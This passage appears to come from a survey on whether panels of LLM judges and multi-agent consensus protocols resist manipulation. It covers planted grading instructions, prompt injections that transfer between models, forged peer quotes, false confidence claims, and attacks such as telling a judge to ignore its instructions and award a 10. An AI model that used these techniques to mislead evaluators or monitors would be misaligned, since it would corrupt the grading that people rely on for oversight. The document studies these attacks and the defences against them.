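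Changing the grading instructions is especially dangerous because a panel's judges usually all receive the same ones. In the study the survey describes, reviewers rated the altered instructions higher than the originals, and the judges still did well on the usual benchmark. The effect also carried over between three models from different developers.

Planted instructions can also transfer between models. Al Masoud and colleagues report that instructions optimised on a small open model succeeded in 88% of attempts against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the judges on the panel. These two models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

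By the jury theorem, an attack that independently misleads each judge more than half the time is even more likely to mislead the majority. If it fools each of three judges in 80% of cases, it fools their majority in about 90%. A robust aggregation rule doesn't help, because the misled judges form the majority and any accurate judge looks like an outlier.

An attack that misleads only a minority of honest judges can still reduce the number of hostile evaluators needed. Suppose it misleads a share m of the honest judges. The hostile evaluators and the misled judges together reach half of the panel when

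α = (1/2 − m) / (1 − m).

If the attack misleads 30% of the honest judges, hostile evaluators need to make up only 29% of the panel. If it misleads 40%, they need only 17%. The usual limit of one half applies only when all the honest judges report correctly.

Some attacks don't carry over well from one judge to another. Inserting symbols into harmful text lowered detection by an average of 12% across ten judges, but it lowered one judge's detection rate from 71.9% to 3.5%. A panel can outvote a judge with an unusual weakness like this. The survey also describes a test in which planted instructions succeeded 10% to 19% of the time against committees of seven different models. Against individual models, such attacks succeeded on average in 50% to 68% of cases for open models and 27% to 44% for stronger commercial ones.

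This is good evidence that mixing models can help, even when their ordinary errors are correlated. It applies mainly to attackers who can't test their material on the whole committee. An attacker who can test it on all seven members would keep only the attempts that mislead at least four.

### What diversity would have to mean

Judges can share a weakness even if they come from several companies and their errors have a low average correlation. Suppose an operator adds to Kohli's nine judges a tenth that picks labels at random. Its errors are uncorrelated with the others', so the average correlation falls from 0.391 to 0.313. The effective number rises from 2.18 to 2.62, slightly above the supposed ceiling, although the new judge contributes no information. A saboteur who tends to be wrong when the others are right would raise the effective number further.

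A useful new judge has to be right on items the rest of the panel gets wrong. The majority of the nine judges was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and the operator should check how many of those a candidate gets right. Adding the candidate also shouldn't make the panel wrong on too many of the other 720. Extra judges can easily lower the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it.

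Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between judges to about 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones and close roughly half of the accuracy gap. It is an open question whether specialised training, different model designs or panels of people and models can achieve this.

Judges are more likely to err differently if they rely on different information. On a programming task, for example, a model could read the code, a second judge could run it against tests, and a person could check whether it does what the user asked. Instructions hidden in the code's comments may persuade the model but don't affect the test results. However, an attacker who knows the tests can write code that passes them and fails elsewhere.

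The operator also has to compare the judges' errors on the kind of material an attacker would submit. Two judges may often disagree about ordinary essays and still follow the same planted instruction. The operator can check for this by collecting answers that have misled one judge, having people label them, and counting how many mislead the others. The collection needs regular updates because attackers will move on to weaknesses it doesn't cover.

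## Does discussion among evaluators correct errors or spread them?

Discussion can let a hostile evaluator influence other evaluators' votes as well as cast its own. Suppose a panel of nine has one hostile evaluator, who always votes for the wrong answer, and eight honest ones, who err independently and are each right 80% of the time. If everyone votes without seeing the others' views, the majority is right in 94% of cases. If the hostile evaluator first sends the others a false argument that changes the minds of a third of those who were right, the majority is right in only 44% of cases.

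Discussion can also improve a verdict. If eight judges overlook a bug in a program and the ninth finds it, separate votes produce an eight-to-one majority for the wrong verdict. In a discussion, the ninth judge could correct the other eight with one message. Huang et al. (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, let agents challenge each other's work and added an inspector that reviews and corrects messages. In the best case, this corrected 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents had made, though that result presumably depends on an honest inspector.

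In DecentLLMs, the network that Jo and Park designed, evaluators score separately, so hostile evaluators can't change the scores that honest ones give. Separate scoring also prevents an evaluator that finds a bug from reporting it to those that missed it.

### Forged quotes

*Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) tested how judges react to another judge's opinion that may be fake. The panel had seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and two answers, and decided which answer was better. Before seeing the answers, each judge also replied to a short question about the detail on which the answers disagreed, such as the number of people in the image.

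Shu then showed judges a statement about that detail before their final verdict and presented it as another panel member's independent judgment. Some statements were other judges' replies. An outside model, instructed to be confident, plausible and wrong, wrote the rest.

| Wrong statement shown to the judge | Correct verdicts overturned, larger dataset | Correct verdicts overturned, smaller dataset |
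|---|---|---|
| Genuine error by another judge | 23.6% | 12.5% |
| Forged statement | 35.4% | 33.2% |

The smaller dataset had only 38 cases with genuine errors, so its first figure is very uncertain. Forged statements overturned between 17.1% and 47.9% of each judge's correct verdicts.

A judge sees only the words, so the same sentence should have the same effect whoever wrote it. The gap between the two rows therefore doesn't show that forgery itself causes the extra damage. Shu tested a related point by showing judges their own earlier replies, labelled either as their own or as a colleague's. The label changed the share of overturned verdicts by only 0.17 percentage points, within the margin of error.

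The outside model wrote the forged statements in short, confident sentences, while the genuine errors came in whatever form the judges used. Genuine errors also exist only for images that some judge misread, whereas a forger can write a false statement about any image. To isolate the effect of forgery, an experimenter would have to match the two kinds of statement for length, style and type of error.

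This matters less for an operator than for the science. An attacker can choose the wording, and the gap shows roughly how much that choice can add to the damage. The effect could be larger, since revising the forged statements against a separate model raised the damage by another 28%.

The attacker needs a way to change the text that a judge receives as a quote. This could mean breaking into the software that passes messages between judges if one company runs the panel, but a hostile evaluator in an open discussion only has to write the message.

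Genuine statements, right and wrong together, raised accuracy by about one percentage point, though the margin of error includes zero. Forged wrong statements lowered it by 20.3 points on the larger dataset. On this evidence, letting judges on a panel quote each other without any check risks a large loss of accuracy for a small gain.

### Checking quotes against earlier votes

Shu's defence uses the replies the judges gave before reading anything from each other. When a judge receives a quote, a program compares it with the majority view in the other judges' early replies. If the two conflict, the program discards the quote, and the judge keeps the verdict it reached without the quote.

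On the larger dataset, this check blocked 84.9% of the false forgeries and 4.9% of the genuine correct statements. With the check, forged statements lowered accuracy by 0.5 points instead of 20.3. The loss would have been about 3 points if the forgeries that got through had been as harmful as the rest. They were probably less harmful because a forgery passes the check only when it matches what most judges already believe, so it rarely changes a verdict.

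The check relies on the majority being both honest and correct. Honest judges often make the same mistakes, and when most of them misread an image, the program approves false quotes and blocks the judge who read it correctly. The judge who found the bug in the earlier example would also be blocked, because its message contradicts eight early votes. The check therefore removes much of the benefit of discussion along with the risk. An operator could send such conflicts to a person instead of discarding the quote, but an attacker could then create extra work for that person with every forgery.

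Shu acknowledges that coordinated forgeries or a blind spot shared by the whole panel might defeat the check. Shu did not test panels of other sizes.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

An open network may have no operator to collect early votes, so its members must decide for themselves whom to believe. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that groups of seven language-model agents can withstand six malicious members. A vote can't do this, because a malicious majority can imitate any pattern of honest reports.

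Part of the explanation is that the "malicious" agents were simply weaker models. In one version, the honest agent was GPT-4o mini and the six malicious ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo. The appendix to the extended version, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), gives a single set of prompts, which ask the model to solve the problem step by step. Its "attack strategies" refer only to where the weaker models are placed in the network.

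The malicious agents were often right. On ten arithmetic problems, chosen because strong models do better on them than weak ones, the seven agents' average accuracy was between 59% and 70% before they exchanged any messages. Even if the one honest agent never made a mistake, the six malicious agents must have been right between 52% and 65% of the time.

The method, CP-WBFT, also uses more information than the answers, since each answer comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, however few agents support it. In an example from the paper, six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 each and one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656, so the group chooses 6.

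A model can state its confidence, or a small classifier can estimate it from the model's internal activations. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers they had marked right or wrong. With the classifier, and with two versions of Llama as the honest and malicious models, the group of models chose the right answer to all ten problems. When the models stated their own confidence, the group was right on 90% to 100% of the arithmetic problems but only 20% to 40% of a set of safety questions.

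The result doesn't contradict the limit on bad majorities, because the classifier brings in trusted judgments from outside the panel. Whoever trained it had known answers and can read every model's activations. The rule lets one correct agent overrule six mistaken ones, so in an open network, the owner of a hostile node could overrule six honest agents by sending false activations or claiming full confidence.

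The study also compared different network shapes. With the classifier, the share of agents that ended up with the right answer was as follows.

| Network shape | Agents with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Every agent linked to every other | 7 of 7 |
| Star with the honest agent at the centre | 7 of 7 |
| Tree, layered or random network | 4 of 7 |
| Chain | 3 of 7 |
| Star with a malicious agent at the centre | 2 of 7 |

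These numbers are consistent with the correct answer travelling one step, from the honest agent to its direct neighbours. In a chain, an agent has at most two neighbours, so the answer reaches at most three agents. The results therefore reflect how many links the honest agent had more than how well each shape resists attack. A confident liar at the centre of a star would reach all seven agents in the same way.

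### Letting the receiver judge

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT with an agent that falsely claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent linked to every other, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69% to 14%.

Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders claim about themselves. The agents in their tests answer questions instead of grading answers, but evaluators could exchange verdicts in the same way. Each round has three steps:

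1. **Exchange.** Every agent sends its current answer to its neighbours, the agents to which it has a direct link.
2. **Filter.** Every agent scores the answers it receives from 0 (clearly wrong) to 1 (clearly right), and removes the F lowest-scoring ones. F is the number of unreliable neighbours that the designer wants each agent to withstand.
3. **Refine.** The agent reads the remaining answers with their scores, and then either keeps its own answer or changes it.

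In the last step, the prompt tells the agent to prefer answers with high scores but to keep its own if it believes that answer is correct.

A filter can also remove good messages, so the network needs enough links for some of them to get through. Lee and colleagues express this requirement as (F+1)-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group.

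In an example with F = 1, eight agents form two rows of four. Each agent is linked to the other three in its row and to the agent directly opposite. The top row has the correct answer and the bottom row has a wrong one, so each agent in the bottom row receives the correct answer from only one neighbour. If every agent in that row filters out that message, the correct answer never spreads to the row. The condition requires 2-robustness here, and this network fails it because no agent has two neighbours in the other row.

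Adding one diagonal link fixes this. The first agent in the bottom row then receives the correct answer from two agents in the top row, and its filter can remove only one of those messages. If this agent switches to the correct answer, the others in its row also receive that answer from two neighbours, so it can spread further.

But the diagonal link also gives an agent in the top row two neighbours with the wrong answer. Which answer spreads depends on both the links and how well the agents score what they receive.

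### What the proof takes for granted

Lee and colleagues prove that on an (F+1)-robust network, honest agents preserve reliable information and pass it on, as long as no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours. If all seven agents are linked to each other, the network is 4-robust, so it meets the condition for F = 3. Some sparser networks also meet it, but a higher F generally requires more links, and every link adds messages to send and score.

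The guarantee depends on how accurate the scores are. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give low scores to correct answers and stay wrong despite having reliable neighbours. The scoring prompt makes this likely, because the model must solve the problem itself before assessing the neighbour's answer. A model that gets the problem wrong will tend to reject the right answer, and honest models that make the same mistake will reject it together. The prompt also allows only a single number as the reply, so a model without a separate reasoning phase can't write out its own solution before scoring.

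Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, give another reason to be cautious about applying such theorems to language models. Their agents sometimes failed to agree in networks where classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm would succeed. Changing the randomness of the answers or the number of rounds didn't solve the problem. Classical filters improved agreement, but how much depended on how robust the network already was. The theorems apply to programs that follow an algorithm exactly, and a model that has only been given instructions may not follow them exactly.

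### Does filtered discussion help?

The tests of Self-Anchored Consensus used seven agents and six rounds. Every test in the table had four strong models, two weaker ones and one hostile agent, except the last, which had four strong models and three hostile agents. The table shows how the agents' average accuracy changed during the discussion, in percentage points. Ranges cover different network shapes.

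| Problems | Strong model | Self-Anchored Consensus | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | +0.4 to +3.0 | −8.7 to −17.5 |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | −2.8 to 0.0 | −32.4 to −54.7 |
| 500 mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B | +5.4 to +6.5 | −2.8 to −11.1 |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −1.0 to −2.8 | −39.5 to −61.9 |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.8 | −51.4 |

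These results are good evidence that agents shouldn't trust how confident their neighbours say they are, but much weaker evidence that agents should discuss at all. In the last test, the four honest agents solved every problem before the discussion began, so a majority vote at that point would have been right every time, by four to three. After six rounds of filtered discussion, the majority was right on 93.3% of problems.

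On AIME 2025, discussion raised the accuracy of the weaker honest agents by 3 to 15 points and lowered that of the strong ones by 5 to 10. On the 500 mathematics problems, the honest majority ended at 73% to 75%, compared with 68% for a single strong agent at the start, but part of that gain may come from voting rather than discussion. The published results don't include a vote taken before the discussion, which would be the fair comparison.

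The hostile agents were also easy to recognise because they sent stored answers that a weaker model had given to a different kind of question. An attacker that wrote a plausible but wrong solution to the actual problem, as Shu's outside model did for images, would be a much harder test of the filter.

### When two answers count as the same

Checking a quote against a majority, or averaging the confidence behind an answer, requires a program that can determine whether two answers agree. This is easy when the answer is a number such as 18, but harder when evaluators give a verdict with written reasons, because they can reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) examined whether a group can certify that its members agree on the reasons too.

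In one study, ten agents, two of them hostile, decided whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and explained why. One kind of attacker gave the same verdict as the honest agents but a corrupted explanation. Counting votes can't detect this attack, yet a developer may use the explanation to improve a model.

A common way to compare texts is to turn each into a vector and measure the angle between the vectors. Xu and colleagues accepted explanations within about 37 degrees of a central one. But a tenth of the honest explanations of the same verdict were more than 57 degrees from their centre. In a small pilot with 40 attacks, the corrupted explanations were typically 33 to 49 degrees from that centre. Any limit wide enough to accept nine tenths of the honest explanations would therefore accept more than half of the attacks.

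A larger test used 200 corrupted explanations and 400 honest ones. With the limit set so that 5% of honest explanations failed, the vector comparison caught at most 8% of the corrupted ones, while a simpler comparison of the wording caught 38% to 80%. However, an attacker who knows the rule could try to evade it by copying the honest agents' vocabulary.

Checking whether the agents' explanations agree makes the verdict no safer than counting votes alone. With ten agents, up to two of them hostile, the proof requires at least seven whose explanations agree. Those seven also share a verdict, so at most three agents can hold another, which leaves a lead of at least four votes. Two hostile agents could not have created that lead, and counting votes is enough to detect it. In a test on 50 claims, the rule with the explanation check and the rule that only counted votes certified the same verdicts.

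Both rules certified 72% of the claims when the hostile agents had to answer without seeing the other answers, but 64% when they could read the honest answers first. Collecting all votes before revealing any avoids this loss.

Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier version of their system, which didn't require such a large lead. Eight honest agents had split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence". Two hostile agents then voted for "supported", tying the vote at five each, and the published rule broke ties in favour of "supported". The system certified that verdict with an apparently valid set of signatures. Without the tie-breaking rule, the attack would have needed a third hostile agent. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed this flaw and reduced the share of certified claims from 90% to 88%.

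Making the answer format stricter did more to separate honest explanations from corrupted ones than improving how free-text answers were compared. In a pilot with eight tasks, the stricter format reduced the variation among honest agents twentyfold, while the corrupted answers stayed as far from the honest ones as before. Operators could, for example, ask evaluators to choose reasons from a fixed list or cite numbered pieces of evidence. But an evaluator who notices a problem that isn't on the list couldn't report it to the others.

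## Is a panel more robust than one hardened model?

A company that wants reliable grades can pay for several judges or spend the money on hardening one. Hardening a model means changing its training, rewriting its instructions or filtering its input to make it harder to mislead.

Whether a panel or one hardened model is the better choice depends on the threat. If someone breaks into the company that supplies a judge and makes the judge favour one product, better instructions don't help, because the attacker already controls the verdict. Other judges can outvote the compromised one. If an honest judge instead reads an answer containing a hidden instruction to award full marks, hardening deals with the problem directly. A panel helps only if most of its members ignore the instruction, and honest judges often share weaknesses.

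Larin and colleagues suggest, based on their tests of Fortytwo, that developers could build robust systems through diversity and mutual checking "rather than hardening individual models".

### Fortytwo's test with distracting text

The main evidence for this claim is an October 2025 test on 198 graduate-level science questions. Researchers added irrelevant text to the questions, such as a remark about a hungry cat on a roof, and measured how much accuracy fell.

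| System | Loss in points | Accuracy with irrelevant text | Accuracy on original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 10.8 | 70.2% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 8.2 | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.55 | 74.45% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 | 83.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.2 | 83.8% | 85% |
| Fortytwo | 0.12 | 85.78% | 85.9% |

The paper reports an average loss of 6.20 points for the single models and calls Fortytwo 52 times more robust. But the losses in these rows average about 5.6 points, and the two most stable single models lost only 1.20 points.

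One question is worth about half a point, so Fortytwo lost the equivalent of a quarter of a question, while GPT-5 and Gemini lost between two and three questions. A gap of about two questions could easily be chance. In a separate test of Fortytwo's components, the complete network scored 84.9% on the same questions, one point below the figure in the table. That difference is eight times the loss attributed to the irrelevant text.

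The table also leaves out the models that Fortytwo used: GPT-OSS 120B, GLM 4.5 and Qwen3 235B. If these models ignore irrelevant text when they work alone, the consensus added nothing. Besides adding irrelevant text, the published example labels the answer options Z, X, C and V instead of A, B, C and D, so a model could lose points for getting the format wrong.

Irrelevant text is also a mild threat, because nobody chose the remark about the cat to produce a particular wrong answer or revised it after seeing which version worked. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the 0.12 points as the loss from prompt injection (planted instructions). Larin and colleagues argue that a planted instruction would have to influence most nodes at once. However, 17 of the 36 nodes they list ran GPT-OSS 120B (they give the total as 35), so an instruction that reliably misled that model would need to mislead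 only two more nodes for a majority. They leave open whether anyone can prove guarantees against specific kinds of attack.

Fortytwo's accuracy stayed above 70% with up to 30% hostile nodes, which is below the one-third limit that Larin and colleagues claim to exceed. The single models in the table reached 81% to 88% on the original questions, so a user who trusts one supplier may do better with a single strong model. Fortytwo's redundancy is mainly useful to people who don't want to depend on any one supplier.

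Another of their tests, which comes closer to comparing one judge with several, had a single model do all the ranking. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.4%, or by about five questions. This is modest evidence for using different judges, though only on questions without attacks. Accuracy fell much further, to 75.8%, when all nodes used the same randomness setting. Much of the network's strength may therefore come from having varied answers to choose from, and a single judge could also choose from varied answers.

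Larin and colleagues estimate that one Fortytwo answer takes about 40 times as much compute as a single model's answer, with 35 parts for writing the answers and 5 for ranking them. The ranking figure looks too low. They assume that a ranking is 5% as long as an answer, so 5 parts would cover about 100 comparisons. But in the design they describe, each of the 35 nodes makes up to 105 comparisons. At 5% each, these would take as much compute as 184 answers. Even at the lower estimate, a fair test would compare the panel with a strong single model that has enough compute for 40 attempts.

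### Three small judges against one large one

Acharya and colleagues compared a panel of three small judges, with 38 billion parameters in total, to a single large judge, Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion. They replaced 30% of every judge's reports with random extreme scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, the geometric median of the small judges then had an error of 1.18, compared with 1.55 for the large judge.

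Simply averaging the same three judges' reports gave an error of about 1.45, so using three judges instead of one accounts for 0.10 of the 0.37-point advantage, and the geometric median accounts for the other 0.27. The median still requires a panel, because a single report has no others to be compared with.

No single judge could have done well in this test. Suppose an answer deserves a 3 on every attribute, and a flawless judge always reports 3. If 30% of its reports become 0 or 4 at random, its error is

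√(0.3 × (3² + 1²)/2) = 1.22.

A judge that never made a mistake would therefore have done slightly worse on such answers than the three small judges did on the benchmark. Hardening the judge couldn't have helped either, because the team replaced the scores after the judges gave them. The comparison measures the real benefit of redundancy, but it doesn't test whether three small judges are harder to mislead than one large judge.

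An operator can sometimes get redundancy from a single model. The team corrupted each report independently, so asking the large judge three times and taking the median would also have protected against occasional technical faults, much as a panel does, though at triple the cost. An operator needs different models when an attacker controls one of them, or when a model repeats the same mistake every time.

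Neither kind of redundancy helps against text that misleads all the judges in the same way, because the geometric median then returns their shared wrong score.

The advantage also varied between benchmarks. On a set of multilingual comparisons, a panel with 89 billion parameters only matched DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to cost, because some large models use a fraction of their parameters for each word.

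### What hardening achieves

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks and eight defences on single judges. They had a weak model write poor answers, checked by hand that they were poor, and added text meant to improve the judge's opinion of them. The strongest attack combined several tricks, such as telling the judge to ignore its earlier instructions and supplying fake reasoning in favour of the answer.

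On translations, this attack raised the scores of about 95% of the poor answers. This counts any increase, however small, beyond what a real improvement in the text would explain. When the judges had to choose between the poor answer and a good one, they failed to choose the good one in 51% of cases, about the rate expected from random choice.

The table shows how the defences performed on translations. The last column gives the share of honest answers that a filter accepted or, for the other defences, how well they preserved the judge's normal scores.

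| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal evaluation preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Marking where the answer begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Repeating the instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning the judge about manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Separating instructions and answer in a strict format | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Rejecting text that a language model finds unusual | 27.7% | 43.3% |
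| The same check on short passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Asking a model whether the answer contains an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Breaking words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |

Changes to the prompt preserved normal evaluation but did little against the attacks. The strict format lowered the attacks' success rate by 6.5 points, from a slightly higher starting level, and the other three prompt changes barely affected it. The defences that did stop attacks also badly impaired normal evaluation. For example, asking a model to detect attacks cut their success rate by more than half, but it also rejected a third of the honest answers.

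If ten out of 1,000 answers contain an attack, the detector would, at these rates, prevent about three successful attacks and reject 330 honest answers. An operator could have people review the rejected answers, but they would have to read hundreds of honest ones.

Li and colleagues score each defence by averaging the share of attacks that succeed and the share of normal evaluation lost. The detector has the lowest average of the defences, 30.3%. But with no defence, 59.7% of attacks succeed and no normal evaluation is lost, which averages to 29.9%, so by this measure doing nothing is slightly better. The average weights both losses equally, though, and an operator who considers a successful attack much worse than a rejected answer should still use the detector.

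Choosing a better prompt may help more than adding a warning. Li and colleagues divided judging prompts into six parts, including the judge's role, the grading criteria and the required format. They changed one part at a time and kept the version that worked best. They report that the resulting prompt resisted several attacks better than existing prompts did. An attacker who knew the new prompt could look for its weaknesses in the same way.

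Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a particular task, gave mixed results. Of the ten judges compared, JudgeLM-13B, which its developers had fine-tuned for judging, was misled least often, but GPT-4o's scores moved the least. Judges designed for step-by-step reasoning had no consistent advantage. The four judges that did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were specialised safety models, which generally agree closely with people on ordinary test sets. Specialised training evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment on text that looks very different from the training examples.

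The tests also covered PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud. Standard attacks had little effect on it, but text that the researchers had optimised and extended with a long ending got past its defences and changed its scores. Testing only against a fixed list of known attacks can therefore make a hardened judge or a panel look safer than it is.

The judges' weaknesses differed enough that a panel might help. On mathematics problems, the average success rate of three attacks ranged from 6.8% against Qwen2.5-7B to 60% against Mistral-7B. But an operator who knows these rates could use Qwen alone. If the operator added Mistral and a third judge that was fooled by 30% of attacks, and the judges' failures were independent, about 22% of attacks would fool the majority, about three times Qwen's own rate. Even without attacks, the best single judge beat the panel on three of Kohli's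 four tests.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* cites these experiments as evidence that voting among judges gives partial protection, but voting isn't one of the eight defences.

### The same attacks on judges and committees

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, did test voting, along with filters. They used four attacks:

- **Plain command.** The text tells the judge to ignore its instructions and award a 10.
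- **Word flood.** A string of long, rare words comes before the command. This idea came from the winning entry in a public competition to write essays that make model judges disagree.
- **Misdirection.** The text starts on topic, breaks the pattern with unusual formatting and then gives the command.
- **Adaptive search.** A program makes many variants of the attack and improves them using the judge's responses.

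An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against single judges and committees of five and seven models.

| Attack | Three open models, each alone | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each alone | Committee of five | Committee of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 61.4% | 31.1% | 18.7% | 12.4% |
| Word flood | 50.6% | 27.0% | 15.3% | 10.2% |
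| Misdirection | 61.0% | 39.9% | 22.5% | 15.8% |
| Adaptive search | 68.1% | 44.3% | 26.8% | 19.3% |

Maloyan and Namiot conclude that committees protect much better than any other defence they tried. They base this partly on the results for filters, which together let through 18.5% of plain commands and 42.1% of the attacks from the adaptive search. But an attack that gets past the filters still has to mislead the judge. If the attacks that get through mislead the judge as often as the blocked ones would have, the risk for one strong judge behind all the filters is the share of attacks that get through multiplied by the rate at which attacks mislead that judge.

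| Attack | One strong judge with filters (estimate) | Committee of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Word flood | 6.0% | 10.2% |
| Misdirection | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| Adaptive search | 18.7% | 19.3% |

On this estimate, a single strong judge with filters does at least as well as seven models without them. It would also be much cheaper, since the two filters that use language models run on very small ones. The estimate may be too optimistic, because text subtle enough to pass a filter may also be better at misleading a judge. Filters also reject honest answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, the filters that looked for unusual text rejected more than half of the honest answers.

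The committees' results are hard to explain. Adaptive search succeeded against the five individual models in 43% to 74% of attempts. If these five formed the committee and failed independently, the attack would mislead a majority in 66% of cases. Even in the best case for the committee, where each attack misleads either exactly two judges or all five, the majority would be wrong 31% of the time, which is higher than the reported rate of 26.8%.

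Sampling error could account for the last few points, but the best possible case is very unlikely. The committees probably faced a weaker test than the individual judges. If the program tuned its text to one judge, many attempts would have failed on the others. Only 35% of such attacks carried over from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The committees also needed 60% agreement to reach a decision, so some attacks may have produced no verdict instead of a false one. Their membership is unclear because the paper names only five models but reports on committees of seven.

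*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) contains the same headline figures, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does suggest a sensible division of labour, in which a filter can recognise the typical wording of planted commands and disagreement within a committee can reveal content that misleads some judges without containing commands.

The comparisons by Larin, Acharya, Maloyan and their colleagues don't settle whether a panel is more robust than one hardened model. A fair test would give the panel and the single judge equal computing budgets and let the attacker tune the text against each complete system. None of the three comparisons is described as meeting both conditions.

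### Which design suits which threat

| Threat | Suitable design | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional technical faults | The median of several reports, even from one model | The same fault affects most of the reports |
| A hostile supplier or node | A panel of judges from separate suppliers | Hostile judges gain a majority |
| Planted commands | A hardened judge with a filter | The filter rejects honest answers, or the attacker rewords the command |
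| False but persuasive content | Judges that check different evidence, such as test results | The judges share a blind spot |

An operator who faces several of these threats might use a panel of hardened, dissimilar judges. If the judges fail independently, voting adds to the benefit of hardening. An attack that misleads each of three judges 20% of the time would mislead the majority 10.4% of the time. Hardening that cuts each judge's failure rate to 5% would cut the panel's to 0.7%.

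However, hardening may also make the judges fail on the same attacks. If all three use the same filter, any attack that passes it reaches all of them. If their developers train them on the same collection of known attacks, the judges may all miss the same new ones. Suppose each hardened judge fails on 5% of attacks, but 4% of attacks mislead all three. The panel then fails on slightly more than 4%, so it is hardly better than one hardened judge but costs three times as much.

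Whether hardened, dissimilar judges would fail separately is therefore something to test. An experimenter could give four systems the same budget:

1. one hardened judge, with the rest of the budget spent on a larger model or better filters
2. one hardened judge that grades each answer three times
3. three different judges without hardening
4. three different hardened judges

The attacker should get the same number of attempts against each system and see the final verdict after each attempt. The experimenter would count the successful attacks and the honest answers that each system grades wrongly or rejects. In a separate round, the attacker would control one judge model in each system, which should defeat the first two systems completely.

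The most useful measurement would be how often an attack that misleads one hardened judge also misleads the other two. If such attacks usually mislead all three, an operator who worries mainly about misleading answers should spend the money on a single judge.
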